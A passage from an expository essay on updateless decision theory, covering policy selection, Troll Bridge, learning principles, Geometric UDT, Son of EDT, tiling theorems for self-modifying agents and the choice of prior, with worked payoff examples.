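An agent that does so before choosing will take both boxes, since that gets it an extra $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. The predictor can't follow all of the agent's reasoning, but it can learn that such agents take both boxes. So it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000.

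An agent using policy selection chooses its policy after so few steps that even the slow predictor can reproduce the choice. The early prices reflect this, so the agent chooses to take only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. If the predictor filled the box whenever it gave this choice a probability of at least 95%, the agent could raise its expected payoff to $1,000,040 by taking only the opaque box 96% of the time.

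Demski had sketched the two-stage method in an earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*. A comment there explains why the method suits logical inductors better than agents that act only on what they can prove. A proof-based agent would have to choose late enough to have proved the predictor reliable, but early enough to prove that the predictor could still follow its choice, and there is probably no such moment. An inductor can learn to trust a predictor without proving it reliable.

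### Troll Bridge

Exploration causes trouble in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring. If the agent crosses because it thinks crossing is best, the troll does nothing. An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous will cross only when it explores, and each explosion will seem to confirm that belief.

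According to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, even an agent that starts out rightly confident will eventually stop crossing the bridge. The argument applies Löb's theorem to the statement X, "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". By the theorem, a proof system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X.

1. Suppose the agent has a proof of X when it chooses its policy.
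2. Suppose it crosses anyway.
3. It can't have crossed because crossing looked best, since the proof would have made it expect an explosion.
4. It must therefore have been exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge.
5. So if X is provable, X is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

Once the agent finds this proof, it crosses only when exploring, which makes X true. Choosing the policy earlier only postpones this. As long as f(n) keeps growing with n, an agent with enough computing time will find the proof before it chooses.

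Demski only sketched this argument. A commenter doubted it would work if traders with 90% of the market's money wanted to cross. The reply was that, in the version of logical induction where a statement's price jumps to 100% as soon as someone proves it, those traders would immediately lose their influence.

### How early is early enough?

In the other problems, success depends on f, and the theory doesn't say how to choose it. To continue the pi example, suppose the inductor needs 200 steps to form sensible beliefs about the predictor and 5,000 to work out the digit. The agent then has to choose its policy somewhere between these two points. An agent with a million steps would do as follows:

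| f(n) | Steps before choosing a policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 20 | Its beliefs are too poor to judge the offer |
| √n | 1,000 | It chooses to pay |
| n/2 | 500,000 | It knows the digit is even and refuses |

The square root works here, but an agent with 25 million steps would know the digit by the time it chose. An agent using the logarithm could have far more steps and still not know the digit when it chose, but it would need about 10⁶⁰ steps in total to have sensible beliefs about the predictor by then. Demski called policy selection a "dirty trick" partly for this reason.

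A commenter suggested adding a third stage, in which an even earlier state of the inductor decides how to use the early one. Another replied that each extra stage gives more protection against harmful knowledge but also gives the least sensible beliefs more influence. According to a further comment, choosing too early and choosing too late have different consequences. An AI system that chooses too early might hand control to beings that don't exist, like the lizards in Demski's example, while one that chooses too late might miss chances to cooperate.

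*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, offers a partial guide. It argues that an agent should update on every fact the predictor will hold fixed when imagining the other outcome, and only then choose a policy.

In its example, the predictor asks for $1 if a bit is 0 and pays $2 if it is 1, provided that the agent would have paid. The agent can look at a second bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which matches the first 75% of the time. If the agent pays whatever it sees, it expects to gain 50 cents. If it pays only when the second bit is 1, it expects to gain 62.5 cents. This is Good's theorem again, applied to policies instead of actions. But if the predictor always imagined the agent seeing a 0, an agent with the selective policy would never get the reward and would lose 12.5 cents on average.

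It is harder to say what a predictor holds fixed when the coin is a digit of pi. To imagine that an odd digit is even, the predictor has to change the results of the agent's calculations, and there are many ways to calculate a digit. Suppose it misses some and the imagined agent still knows the real answer. An agent could then adopt a policy of refusing if the digit is even and paying if it is odd, when nobody will ask it to pay. If odd and even are equally likely, this policy is worth $500, compared with $450 for always paying. If the predictor changes every calculation, the imagined agent concludes that the digit is even and refuses, so the real agent gets nothing.

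The payoff therefore depends on how the agent calculates, not just on its policy. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair. The standard argument for UDT also excludes such problems, since it assumes that only the policy affects the payoff.

Sometimes no f is early enough. Suppose a creator wants flowers and switches an agent on only if its code shows that it will plant them. Planting is a burden to the agent, but not existing would be worse. The agent will choose to plant if it doesn't yet know whether it exists. But if its initial information includes sense data or facts about itself, it knows from the first step that it exists.

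With policy selection, the agent also can't change its policy once it has chosen one. The policy might be sophisticated enough to copy better ones, but Demski wanted a system that could keep thinking about which policy to use.

### Two principles of learning

In 2024, Demski stated two principles for an agent that keeps learning. P₀ is the agent's initial prior, and Pₜ is its beliefs after updating on everything it has observed by time t.

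- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are ones that UDT would recommend with Pₙ as its prior.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent does what UDT would recommend with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) increases over time without limit.

Under Learning-UDT, the agent's later decisions have to be best according to its old beliefs as well as its new ones: P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. This is possible only if the same decisions eventually become best according to all of these priors. An agent that follows Eventual Learning uses one prior at a time and stops using the older ones.

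The difference shows when the predictor asks for $100 every week over the same coin. Under P₀, the best policy is to pay forever. Under P₁, which includes the news that the coin landed heads, the best policy is to refuse. No agent can do both, so no agent can satisfy Learning-UDT in this case.

An agent that follows Eventual Learning pays for a while and then stops. Suppose f(t) is a tenth of t, rounded down to a whole week. If the agent first sees the coin in week 1, it pays for nine weeks, a total of $900, and refuses from week 10 on. If it first sees the coin in week 50, it pays 450 times, because the delay grows with the agent's age.

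If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, the same agent can keep paying. In week 100 it chooses its policy using the beliefs it had in week 10, which include ten weeks of evidence about the predictor but not the latest toss. If those ten weeks also ruled out Lizard World, the agent no longer acts for the sake of the lizards' rewards.

An agent that always uses its latest beliefs satisfies Eventual Learning, with f(t) = t, even though it is completely updateful. It doesn't generally satisfy Learning-UDT. With a new coin each week, it refuses to pay every time the coin lands heads, while P₀ may recommend paying. A footnote in Demski's post says that such an agent counts as "Learning UDT", but by the post's own definitions this is true only of Eventual Learning. The footnote would be correct if Learning-UDT only required the agent to use each Pₙ at some point. A commenter read the definition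 that way, and Demski replied that after a certain time all decisions must agree with Pₙ.

Demski wanted the agent to learn slowly enough that it would eventually pay when the predictor used a new coin each time. Eventual Learning doesn't guarantee this, because it sets no upper limit on how fast f can grow. Demski didn't fully endorse the principle, and used it mainly to show that UDT can fail to learn. It remains an open problem whether ordinary UDT could satisfy Learning-UDT with a prior broad enough for learning, though Demski thought Diffractor had made some progress.

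Eventual Learning also gives up dynamic consistency. In week 9, the agent in the example still chooses by P₀, which values each later payment at $4,950 before discounting. If it could, it would bind itself to keep paying after week 10. Demski's imaginary critic objects that such an agent has a reason to make itself more updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody, to Demski's knowledge, had proved a tiling theorem for UDT, and that an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance anyway. Demski and colleagues have since sketched tiling results for several versions of UDT, so the reply now depends mainly on the claim about broad priors.

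### Bargaining over five requests

Another way to limit the payments is to treat the two results of the coin toss as parties to a negotiation. Demski credits this idea to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor. Under *Nash bargaining*, a standard rule for sharing the benefits of cooperation, the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without one.

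In Demski's example, the agent has $500 and the predictor will ask for $100 five times over the same coin flip. If the agent pays k times, it ends up with 500 − 100k dollars after heads and 500 + 10,000k dollars after tails. Demski assumes that both sides would have nothing if bargaining failed, so the rule is to choose the k that maximizes (500 − 100k)(500 + 10,000k).

| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product | Average wealth |
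|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 | $25,250 |

The product is highest when the agent pays twice. An agent that maximized its average wealth would pay all five times.

This result has less to do with learning than it seems. An ordinary updateless agent would also pay exactly twice if it gave the coin even odds and valued each doubling of its wealth equally, because maximizing the product of two amounts is the same as maximizing the average of their logarithms. If that agent started with $5,000, it would pay all five times.

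The answer also depends on what happens if the talks fail. If each side could keep its $500, the heads side would lose from any payment, so it wouldn't agree to one. Demski recognizes that the side that pays has no reason to accept an isolated mugging, and imagines it accepting one as part of a larger bargain.

### Geometric UDT

*Geometric UDT* develops the bargaining idea into a definite proposal, meant to model some of the ideas behind open-minded updatelessness. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. If the hypotheses can't agree, it falls back on π_b, the policy that an updateful agent would follow. For each hypothesis, the gain from some other policy π is

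E(U | Hᵢ, π) − E(U | Hᵢ, π_b),

where E is expected utility. The agent chooses the policy with the highest product of gains.

A commenter noticed that the formula needs a small fix, because the product of two losses is positive. In the earlier example, an AI system has to learn whether people value puppies, worth 90, or rainbows, worth 100. If each value concerns only its own world, making the wrong thing in both worlds gives losses of 90 and 100, whose product is 9,000. Following the evidence is the fallback, so its product is zero, and the worst available policy scores highest. The agent must therefore be limited to policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than the fallback.

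With this repair, the proposal avoids the outcome that worried Demski. When the values concern both worlds equally, ordinary UDT always makes rainbows, which leaves the puppy hypothesis with 0 instead of the 90 it would get from an updateful system. Geometric UDT rules this policy out. It allows the system to follow the evidence, but it also allows the system to make puppies where people value rainbows and rainbows where people value puppies, since both policies give the hypotheses 90 and 100. If each hypothesis gave even slightly less weight to the other world than to its own, Geometric UDT would allow only the policy of following the evidence.

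However, the guarantee applies to each hypothesis's total, not to what happens in the real world. Suppose puppies were easier to make in the world where people value rainbows, and rainbows easier to make in the world where people value puppies, so that each was worth twice as much there. Making each in the world where it is easier to make would then raise the hypotheses' totals to 180 and 200. People who valued puppies would find themselves in a universe full of rainbows, with all their puppies in a world that isn't real. That is the right outcome by their values if they care equally about both worlds, but it would be a disaster if the system had misjudged how much they care about worlds that aren't real.

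The agent also has to decide how to divide its prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, paying would yield $100 less than the fallback under the heads hypothesis, so the agent refuses. If one hypothesis covers both results, paying raises its expected value from $0 to $450, so the agent pays. Much like f in policy selection, the choice of hypotheses therefore determines which facts the agent can be updateless about. The essay suggests raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, which makes the result depend less on how the agent divides its prior. But the agent would still refuse to pay if heads were a separate hypothesis.

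An agent that follows Geometric UDT still maximizes expected utility under some prior. The essay calls this the *fair* prior, to distinguish it from the *honest* prior that represents the agent's actual beliefs. In the example where puppies and rainbows matter equally in both worlds, the honest prior gives each hypothesis 50%, while the fair prior gives puppies about 52.6%. Under the fair prior, following the evidence and always making rainbows have the same expected utility, so the agent also needs the bargaining rule to lead it to follow the evidence.

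The proposal has trouble when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the product of the gains can never rise above zero, even if some policy would benefit every other hypothesis. With a very broad set of hypotheses, each might have an exact opposite, and then any policy that improved on the fallback for one hypothesis would be worse for another. According to the essay, this is likely to be common with machine learning methods. Its suggested solution is to bargain only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that almost certainly includes human values.

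### Can an agent keep some of both benefits?

Soto doubted that any such compromise could escape the trade-off between learning and coordination. In a comment on Demski's post, Soto argued that someone might punish the agent for any update, even one about which prior to use, so there is no general way to tell in advance which updates are safe.

Demski replied that an agent could accept the predictor's offer a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time. This would capture some of the gains from being updateless without giving up too much if the coin had landed heads. Soto thought this was misleading, because an agent that faces five identical decisions can pay in some and refuse in others, but still has to give up one benefit or the other in each. Demski saw no conflict between the two views and added that an agent could even compromise within a single decision by choosing at random.

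In the bargaining example, both are right. An agent that pays twice gets some of each benefit, keeping $300 after heads and gaining $20,000 after tails. But each of its three refusals lowers its average wealth by $4,950, and choosing at random would just average the results of paying and refusing. An agent that trusts its prior and values every dollar equally therefore has no reason to compromise. Compromise makes sense if the agent doubts its prior or wants to avoid very bad results under either outcome.

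Soto and Demski still disagree about what to study. Soto thinks the trade-off has no general solution, so researchers should examine the priors that people actually have and the environments they actually face. Soto has allowed that the problem may be solvable for particular priors. Demski wants general results about how to design AI systems, starting from simple assumptions and gradually making them more realistic. Demski expects the main conclusions to hold as the assumptions change, much as most of Newton's predictions still held after general relativity.

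### Limiting the links between branches

One such assumption limits how much one possible branch can depend on what the agent does in another. An agent whose prior respected this limit could keep UDT and still learn. For example, if the prior allowed for a predictor that asked for $100 every week but stopped after a year, the agent would pay at most $5,200. After that, nothing in the other branch would depend on its actions, and it could do whatever looked best in its own branch.

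Demski compares this with assuming that there are no traps. Imagine a learner with 1,000 days left that can earn $1 a day from a familiar machine or try an unfamiliar one. It thinks the unfamiliar machine has a 40% chance of paying $2 a day and a 60% chance of ending all its earnings for good. Trying the machine is worth $800 in expectation and the safe option is worth $1,000, so the learner stays with the familiar machine and never finds out what the other one does. A permanent link between branches can similarly prevent UDT from learning, so researchers might also assume that there are no such links.

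Demski's imaginary critic objects that an agent shouldn't believe in a limit on links just because the limit would be convenient. Demski suspects the limit may have a better justification. A link exists only because the agent believes that its choice in one branch matches something in another, and an agent with limited computing power can hold only a finite number of such beliefs at once. Some versions of UDT for limited agents might therefore already include the assumption that links are limited.

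But an agent that can consider only a limited number of links at once can still consider many more over its lifetime. The weekly predictor needs only one link at a time, as long as the agent accepts a new one each week. A single link can also stop an agent from learning if its reward is as large as the one the lizards offer.

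## The case for updating and committing only when a reason appears

The compromises described so far start with an updateless agent and find ways for it to learn. We can also start with an agent that updates on everything it observes and commits only when it sees that doing so would benefit it. It never commits for the sake of a world it has already ruled out, but it misses whatever it could have gained by committing before the idea occurred to it.

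### Three ways to carry out a plan

Philosophers distinguish three ways of handling a series of choices. A *naive* agent adopts the plan that looks best now, without asking whether it will follow through. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want at each later stage and picks the best of the plans it would follow. A *resolute* agent, of the kind Edward McClennen defended in 1990, adopts the best plan and then follows it because it chose that plan earlier.

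Suppose each of them hears about a counterfactual mugging before the coin is tossed. They will be asked for $100 if it lands heads and may receive $1,000 if it lands tails. Someone also offers to sell them a contract that would force them to pay the $100.

| Agent | Plan before the toss | Action after heads | Expected value without the contract | Most it would pay for the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
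| Naive | Pay | Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $450 |
| Resolute | Pay | Pay | $450 | $0 |

The naive agent sees no use for the contract because it wrongly expects to pay anyway. The sophisticated agent never planned to pay, so it is dynamically consistent even though it refuses the mugging. If it can get the contract for free, it does as well as the resolute agent.

On the simplest reading, a resolute agent keeps to a plan it actually adopted, while an updateless agent keeps to the plan it would have adopted. The updateless agent therefore pays even if it first hears of the game after seeing heads.

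The usual objection to resolute choice is that an earlier plan gives an agent no reason to act once the options that justified it have gone. Johan Gustafsson makes this objection in a debate about agents that cannot rank two options, A and B. Such an agent might give up A for B, and then get the chance to swap B for a slightly worse version of A. A resolute agent refuses the swap because it could have had A. Gustafsson replies that A is no longer available, so it shouldn't matter that the agent could once have chosen it. By the same reasoning, an agent that has seen heads should ignore the $1,000. But the cases differ in one way that matters to defenders of UDT, since nobody offered or withheld A because of what the agent would do later.

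Soto calls a decision theory dynamically stable if it always acts as its resolute version would. A commenter found this definition "a bit question-begging", because it builds resoluteness into the standard, and asked whether instability in this sense is a fault.

### Recommending a different theory

Dai's test is whether an agent would keep its decision theory if it could adopt any other. Philosophers already use a similar test. They call a theory *self-recommending* if an agent using it to choose among decision theories may permissibly choose that same theory. A commenter on Soto's post pointed out the similarity, citing work by Skyrms from 1982, Meacham from 2010 and Pettigrew from 2023. The commenter suspected that sophisticated choice fails the test, but thought the answer might depend on how one interprets it.

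Before the toss, a sophisticated agent would rather be one that pays, but after heads it would rather stay as it is. An updateless agent has the same preference both times, provided its prior describes the game correctly.

A defender of updating can accept this and deny that it matters. If an eccentric gave $1,000 to every agent that abandoned UDT, UDT would recommend its own replacement, and few people would think this refuted it. Defenders of UDT exclude such cases as unfair because the cases reward a way of thinking instead of a policy. The defender of updating can say that counterfactual mugging is also a special case, in which a predictor rewards agents for being disposed to act against the interests they have once the coin lands heads. An updateful agent that sees such an offer coming can change its disposition and collect the reward.

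Weatherson (2024) gives a related reason for caution in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, a paper on EDT and CDT. It argues that higher average returns in chosen cases show little, because for almost any two theories we can find cases where one does better. The same is true here, since counterfactual mugging favours updateless agents and Lizard World favours updateful ones.

### Committing with what one knows now

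Cole Wyeth developed the updateful position in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). Wyeth accepts the standard arguments for consistent beliefs but thinks UDT takes consistency too far. A prior that captures nothing about reality is a set of mistaken beliefs. Such mistakes usually do limited harm, because agents with reasonable priors come to agree as they learn. But an updateless agent keeps acting on its early mistakes, and Wyeth "would not build a robot that way." If the agent is also updateless about logic, it may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

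Wyeth spent a week talking to updateless decision theorists and found that they disagreed about how far back an agent's commitments should reach. One answer is as far as possible, even to before the agent existed, in case somebody studied its code when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then have to choose its policy knowing only what it could work out about the universe by pure reason. A more moderate answer is to start from the time when the agent knows the basic facts about its world. Wyeth argues that the agent can't simply make all its commitments at that time, because no agent can think through every useful one at once, so it needs some way to honour those it thinks of later.

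Wyeth instead proposes applying EDT to the choice of a policy, using everything the agent currently knows. The agent that EDT would turn itself into is called *Son of EDT*. It should succeed in problems like Newcomb's as long as it anticipated facing them, which Wyeth considers a reasonable requirement.

Lizard World shows the advantage of committing late, since updating first can make an agent more willing to pay the predictor. Suppose an agent's prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1/1,000, and the lizards offer $10 million for refusing to pay on Earth. If the agent is updateless, it refuses a mugging with a $10,000 reward, because under its prior refusing has an expected value of $10,000 and paying about $4,945. If it instead considers commitments only after a year on Earth, when it has ruled out the lizards, it commits to paying and expects to gain $4,950.

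The agent still has to decide how general its commitments should be. It could resolve to keep every commitment it would make now if it had thought of it. This covers muggings it hasn't foreseen, but it ties the agent's later choices to its current beliefs, just as UDT ties them to the prior. If the agent instead makes one specific commitment at a time, it can keep learning, but it will miss the muggings it fails to foresee. This is Soto's trade-off again, although the agent now faces it with more knowledge.

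Wyeth also admits that Son of EDT may inherit many of UDT's problems if it can modify itself freely, because it might start doing so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth suggests that it may need to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should modify itself, and by then its logical beliefs would have improved. Otherwise, designers should give a new agent the tools to modify itself only if they can undo the changes and restart it. These are hopes about how such an agent would develop, and Wyeth calls the scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle".

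Another argument is that people who debate decision theory already work this way, using everything they know about agents in this universe to ask which policy would be best. Wyeth doubts that this process could lead to anything better than Son of EDT. However, it could also lead people to build an updateless agent, with a prior chosen using what they know.

### Dropping the worlds that didn't happen

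In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?*, Wyeth distinguishes three theories: action theory is about choosing an action, policy theory is about choosing a policy that others may read, and agent theory is about building a physical agent. In *Coherent Care*, Demski attributes a similar view to the decision theorist Daniel Herrmann, who holds that UDT determines which policy is best, EDT determines which action is best, and the two need not conflict. Demski rejects this view, arguing mainly that an agent is a collection of related decisions with a shared purpose.

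Herrmann also has a more basic reason for leaving the tails world out of the calculation. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposes that a model of an agent's choices should include only events the agent considers possible, a condition called *austerity*. Leonard Savage's classic theory violates this condition because it requires the agent to rank every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including an act that would start a nuclear war if it rained. In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, the agent ranks only propositions it can take seriously.

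An austere agent that has seen heads has no tails world to consider, but Herrmann argues that it can still learn from its mistakes. People often learn by asking what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and on Herrmann's account much of this reasoning is really about the future. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which holds $100, and always finds out afterwards what was in both. When it thinks "I should have entered the other room", the useful part is that a room of that kind may be the better choice next time. Herrmann grants that some uses of counterfactuals cannot be translated into reasoning about the future.

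A commenter asked whether such an agent would do badly the first time it met a predictor and then change its decision theory to do better in similar situations. If the predictor tosses a new coin every week, an agent caught by surprise in the first week can refuse to pay, commit itself before the second toss, and expect $450 a week from then on. If the predictor keeps using the result of the first toss, the agent never pays. Austerity doesn't prevent an agent from committing itself, because the tails world belongs in its model until it learns how the coin landed.

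### Commitments that come too late

The updateful strategy forgoes the expected gain from every counterfactual mugging in which the agent learns the result before it can commit. A CDT agent must commit even earlier, before the predictor examines it.

| When the agent can first bind itself | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines it | $450 | $450 | $450 |
| After the examination, with the coin still covered | $0 | $450 | $450 |
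| After it has seen how the coin landed | $0 | $0 | $450 |

These are expected values under the beliefs an agent would have had before the toss, assuming the coin is fair. If the coin was heavily weighted towards heads, an agent that failed to commit may have saved itself money.

A harder case arises when somebody predicts the agent using information from its creation. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a rogue researcher inspects an AI system's original source code to predict whether it would give in to blackmail. The system would do better to modify itself so that it would refuse. But if it uses CDT, it sees no benefit in doing so, even if the researcher hasn't yet looked at the code, because nothing it does now can change the original. The paper says that EDT is unstable in a similar way. Wyeth accepts that Son of EDT may do worse than UDT "around boundary conditions"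 at its creation, and this case is an example.

How much these losses matter depends on how often others act on predictions the agent had no chance to influence. A system whose original code is widely available could lose often. An agent that meets few predictors, and usually hears of their offers in advance, may lose less this way than it would by acting on a bad prior for its whole lifetime.

### Would it turn itself into an updateless agent?

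Demski's imaginary critic says that an updateful agent has an incentive to make itself updateless. If so, such an agent may update only until it modifies itself. Counterfactual mugging does create this incentive. But the agent would choose its new policy using the beliefs it has when it modifies itself rather than its original prior, so it would still refuse to pay if it had already seen the coin land heads.

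In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Lukas Finnveden argues that EDT would not become updateless in the usual sense, even about later events. Finnveden's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two successor agents, one built by Alice and one by Bob. Each agent can pay $1 to send $10 to the other side. Alice can build either a program that never pays or an agent that uses an updateless version of EDT. Neither side can observe or predict what the other does.

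Alice believes there is a 50% chance Bob will build an updateless agent, and that any two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike. She also believes her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his successor will do.

An updateless successor would pay. From its point of view, paying is evidence that Bob's successor also pays if it is updateless, so paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and not paying is worth nothing. Alice sees the situation differently:

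| Alice builds | Bob builds an updateless agent | Bob builds one that never pays | Alice's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An updateless agent | +$9 | −$1 | +$4 |
| A program that never pays | +$10 | $0 | +$5 |

She therefore builds the program that never pays. Her successor's decision would be correlated with that of Bob's successor, but her own decision about what to build isn't correlated with Bob's, so an updateless successor would spend her dollar without benefiting her. If she thought that building an updateless agent made Bob more than ten percentage points more likely to build one too, she would do it. Building one would also be much better if each side could see what the other had built. Finnveden expects the result to generalize, so that Son of EDT would help the agents whose choices were correlated with its parent's and would look for evidence about who they were.

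A comment on Demski's 2024 post extended this argument to UDT. An updateless agent's later decisions may correlate with things that its earlier decisions don't, so the earlier self may not want the later self to act on those correlations. If so, UDT doesn't tile either.

Demski replied that tiling always depends on assumptions, so we should ask under what conditions a theory tiles. We could exclude the counterexample by assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. The commenter agreed that this would probably work but thought it was a big assumption. Suppose a human decides whether to program an AI system to take some action, and a superintelligence descended from that system considers the same action 1,000 years later. The human's decision probably correlates most with the decisions of other humans and other evolved species, while the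 superintelligence's probably correlates most with those of other superintelligences.

Demski regards such assumptions as sanity checks. Demski would count it as a success if UDT failed to tile without them but still chose a sensible successor, and thinks UDT may need a more general form. This is a reasonable defence of UDT as a research programme, but it weakens the argument against updating. If a sensible agent may choose a successor unlike itself, then showing that an updateful agent would do so is no longer a decisive objection to updating.

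### What the tiling theorems prove

In 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched tiling theorems for UDT 1.1 and UDT 1.0 to fill a gap Demski had noted a year earlier. The theorem for UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, is short. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it and is therefore just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes everything, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust. They want a result in which an agent trusts its later self without being able to predict exactly what that self will do.

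UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, so it is a better test. The main theorem says that it never strictly prefers to modify itself if five assumptions hold:

- Each self-modification changes the response to only one other observation, and does not force further self-modifications.
- Forcing a later action is worth the same as behaving identically now and having the policy already include that action.
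- The agent knows that it uses UDT 1.0, even if it can't predict the results.
- Its best response to one observation doesn't change when it also plans the best response to another.
- It values its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew exactly what that choice would be.

The last assumption is strong. The paper compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned working note, relaxes the assumption slightly. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, no self-modification can look better by more than ε. For agents with limited computing power, Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures.

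The fairness assumptions also exclude Finnveden's example, in which the same outward behaviour has a different value depending on how it comes about. If Alice forces her successor not to pay, she expects $5, because Bob's successor may pay anyway. If an updateless successor decides for itself not to pay, she expects nothing, because Bob's successor probably decides the same. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) similarly assumes that what an agent perceives does not depend on how it has modified itself, and uses this to show that some agents avoid dangerous self-modifications. That assumption would often be false among rivals who watch one another for signs of commitment.

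These theorems give conditions under which an agent that is already updateless has no reason to change. They do not show that an updateful agent would become updateless. Demski and colleagues also observe that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences. An updateful agent that binds itself forever therefore has to trust its judgment at that moment, much as an updateless agent has to trust its prior.

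### Updating only on mathematics

A commenter suggested a middle position to Soto, in which an agent is updateless about observations but updateful about mathematics. Such an agent need not lose every counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi. If it expects the mugging before it has computed the digit, it can commit itself, for example by building another agent.

In a comment on Demski's 2024 post, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a version of this view in which an agent relies on its prior about physics but learns about logic. The formal version is a *no-regret* condition, which usually means that the agent's average shortfall against the best alternative shrinks towards zero over time. Kosoy believed that this condition implies something like Demski's principle of Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it.

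Soto had two objections to the other commenter. The lesser was that there is no sharp line between mathematics and observation, though Soto was willing to assume that all superintelligences would come to draw it in the same place. The greater was that rivals would not respect the line. Soto would gladly update on mathematics if sure that everyone else would, but thought this unlikely because agents with different priors might commit before their beliefs converged. The proposed remedy, binding oneself in advance, has the same weakness, since the agent may have to do so before it has thought about much. Even so, Soto thought it likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe.

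The middle position answers Wyeth's complaint about agents that stay wrong about mathematics forever. It does not help with Lizard World, because an agent learns from observation that it is on Earth, and on this view observations do not change the prior.

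## Which prior should an agent commit to?

An agent that is updateless about anything has to choose its policy using some earlier set of beliefs. Much of the disagreement described so far is about which beliefs it should use. The usual way of stating decision problems makes this question easy to miss.

### Where the fair coin comes from

An agent facing a counterfactual mugging already knows that the coin landed heads. Demski points out that readers go back to even odds for the coin when they work out what UDT recommends. They can translate Newcomb's problem into probabilities more or less as stated, but in a counterfactual mugging they have to infer what the agent might have believed earlier from what it knows now.

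Readers also assume that the predictor is genuine. Suppose the agent's prior says that a person making this request is a real predictor with probability g and otherwise a swindler, who always claims that the coin landed heads. Paying is worth $450 if the predictor is real and loses $100 to a swindler, so its expected value is 550g − 100 dollars. The agent should pay only if g is above 2/11, or about 18%, but the story doesn't include a value for g. The agent could make its policy depend on the predictor's credentials, but then its prior would have to specify how often swindlers have good ones.

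William MacAskill's objection to judging choices by a prior depends on a similar gap. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. MacAskill took the prior to favour avocado, but it does so only if it leaves out the tasting. If the prior allows for the tasting, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich tasted better, so a UDT agent also picks hummus.

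CDT and EDT avoid this difficulty because they work from current beliefs. Demski's essay *Coherent Care* treats the need for a prior as only a small drawback for agents whose design already includes one, such as AIXI, an idealized agent that starts from a version of Solomonoff's prior. People have no design specification that states their prior.

### Four candidates

A very broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, gives some probability to Lizard World. There are also many Solomonoff priors to choose from. Each weights a world mainly by the length of its shortest program, halving the weight for every extra bit, and that length depends on the programming language. Suppose the programs for the heads and tails worlds are equally long in one language, but the tails program is four bits longer in another. In the second language, the odds against tails are 16 to 1, so its probability is 1/17. Paying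 is worthwhile only if the probability of tails is above 1/11, so an agent using the first language pays and an agent using the second refuses. An updateful agent can usually ignore a factor of 16 because a little evidence will outweigh it, but the factor keeps affecting an updateless agent's decisions because the agent always uses its original prior.

Another option is to use whatever the agent believes when it adopts UDT. These beliefs are definite, and they reflect everything the agent has learned, so it won't act for the sake of worlds it has already ruled out. Wyeth's Son of EDT starts from much the same beliefs. But the date of adoption may be an accident. If the agent learns on Monday how the coin landed, it will pay if it adopted UDT on Sunday and refuse if it waited until Tuesday. Any mistakes in its beliefs at the time of adoption also become part of its prior.

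If people are building the agent, they could give it their own beliefs, as Demski's imaginary critic recommends. A broader prior would lead the agent to sacrifice things its builders care about for worlds they don't believe in, while a better-informed one might lead it to refuse trades they would endorse. But nobody can write down their own prior. Gelman (2012) raises this problem for statisticians in *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics*, arguing that anyone who could construct a prior they really believed could just as well look at the data and write down what they believed afterwards.

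The remaining candidate is the prior that the agent or its designers would endorse on reflection. Macé and colleagues have an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities, and one of them later commented that the original proposal also allowed for "philosophy", meaning reflection on how to set priors. Demski calls the right prior "subjectively objective". *Probability is Subjectively Objective* attributes a view of this kind to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought that probabilities exist only in the mind but that each state of partial information has one correct prior. Even if Jaynes was right, an updateless agent would still have to decide which state of information to start from, and the other three candidates differ largely on that choice. The agent may also have to act long before it finishes reflecting.

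### How much mathematics should the prior contain?

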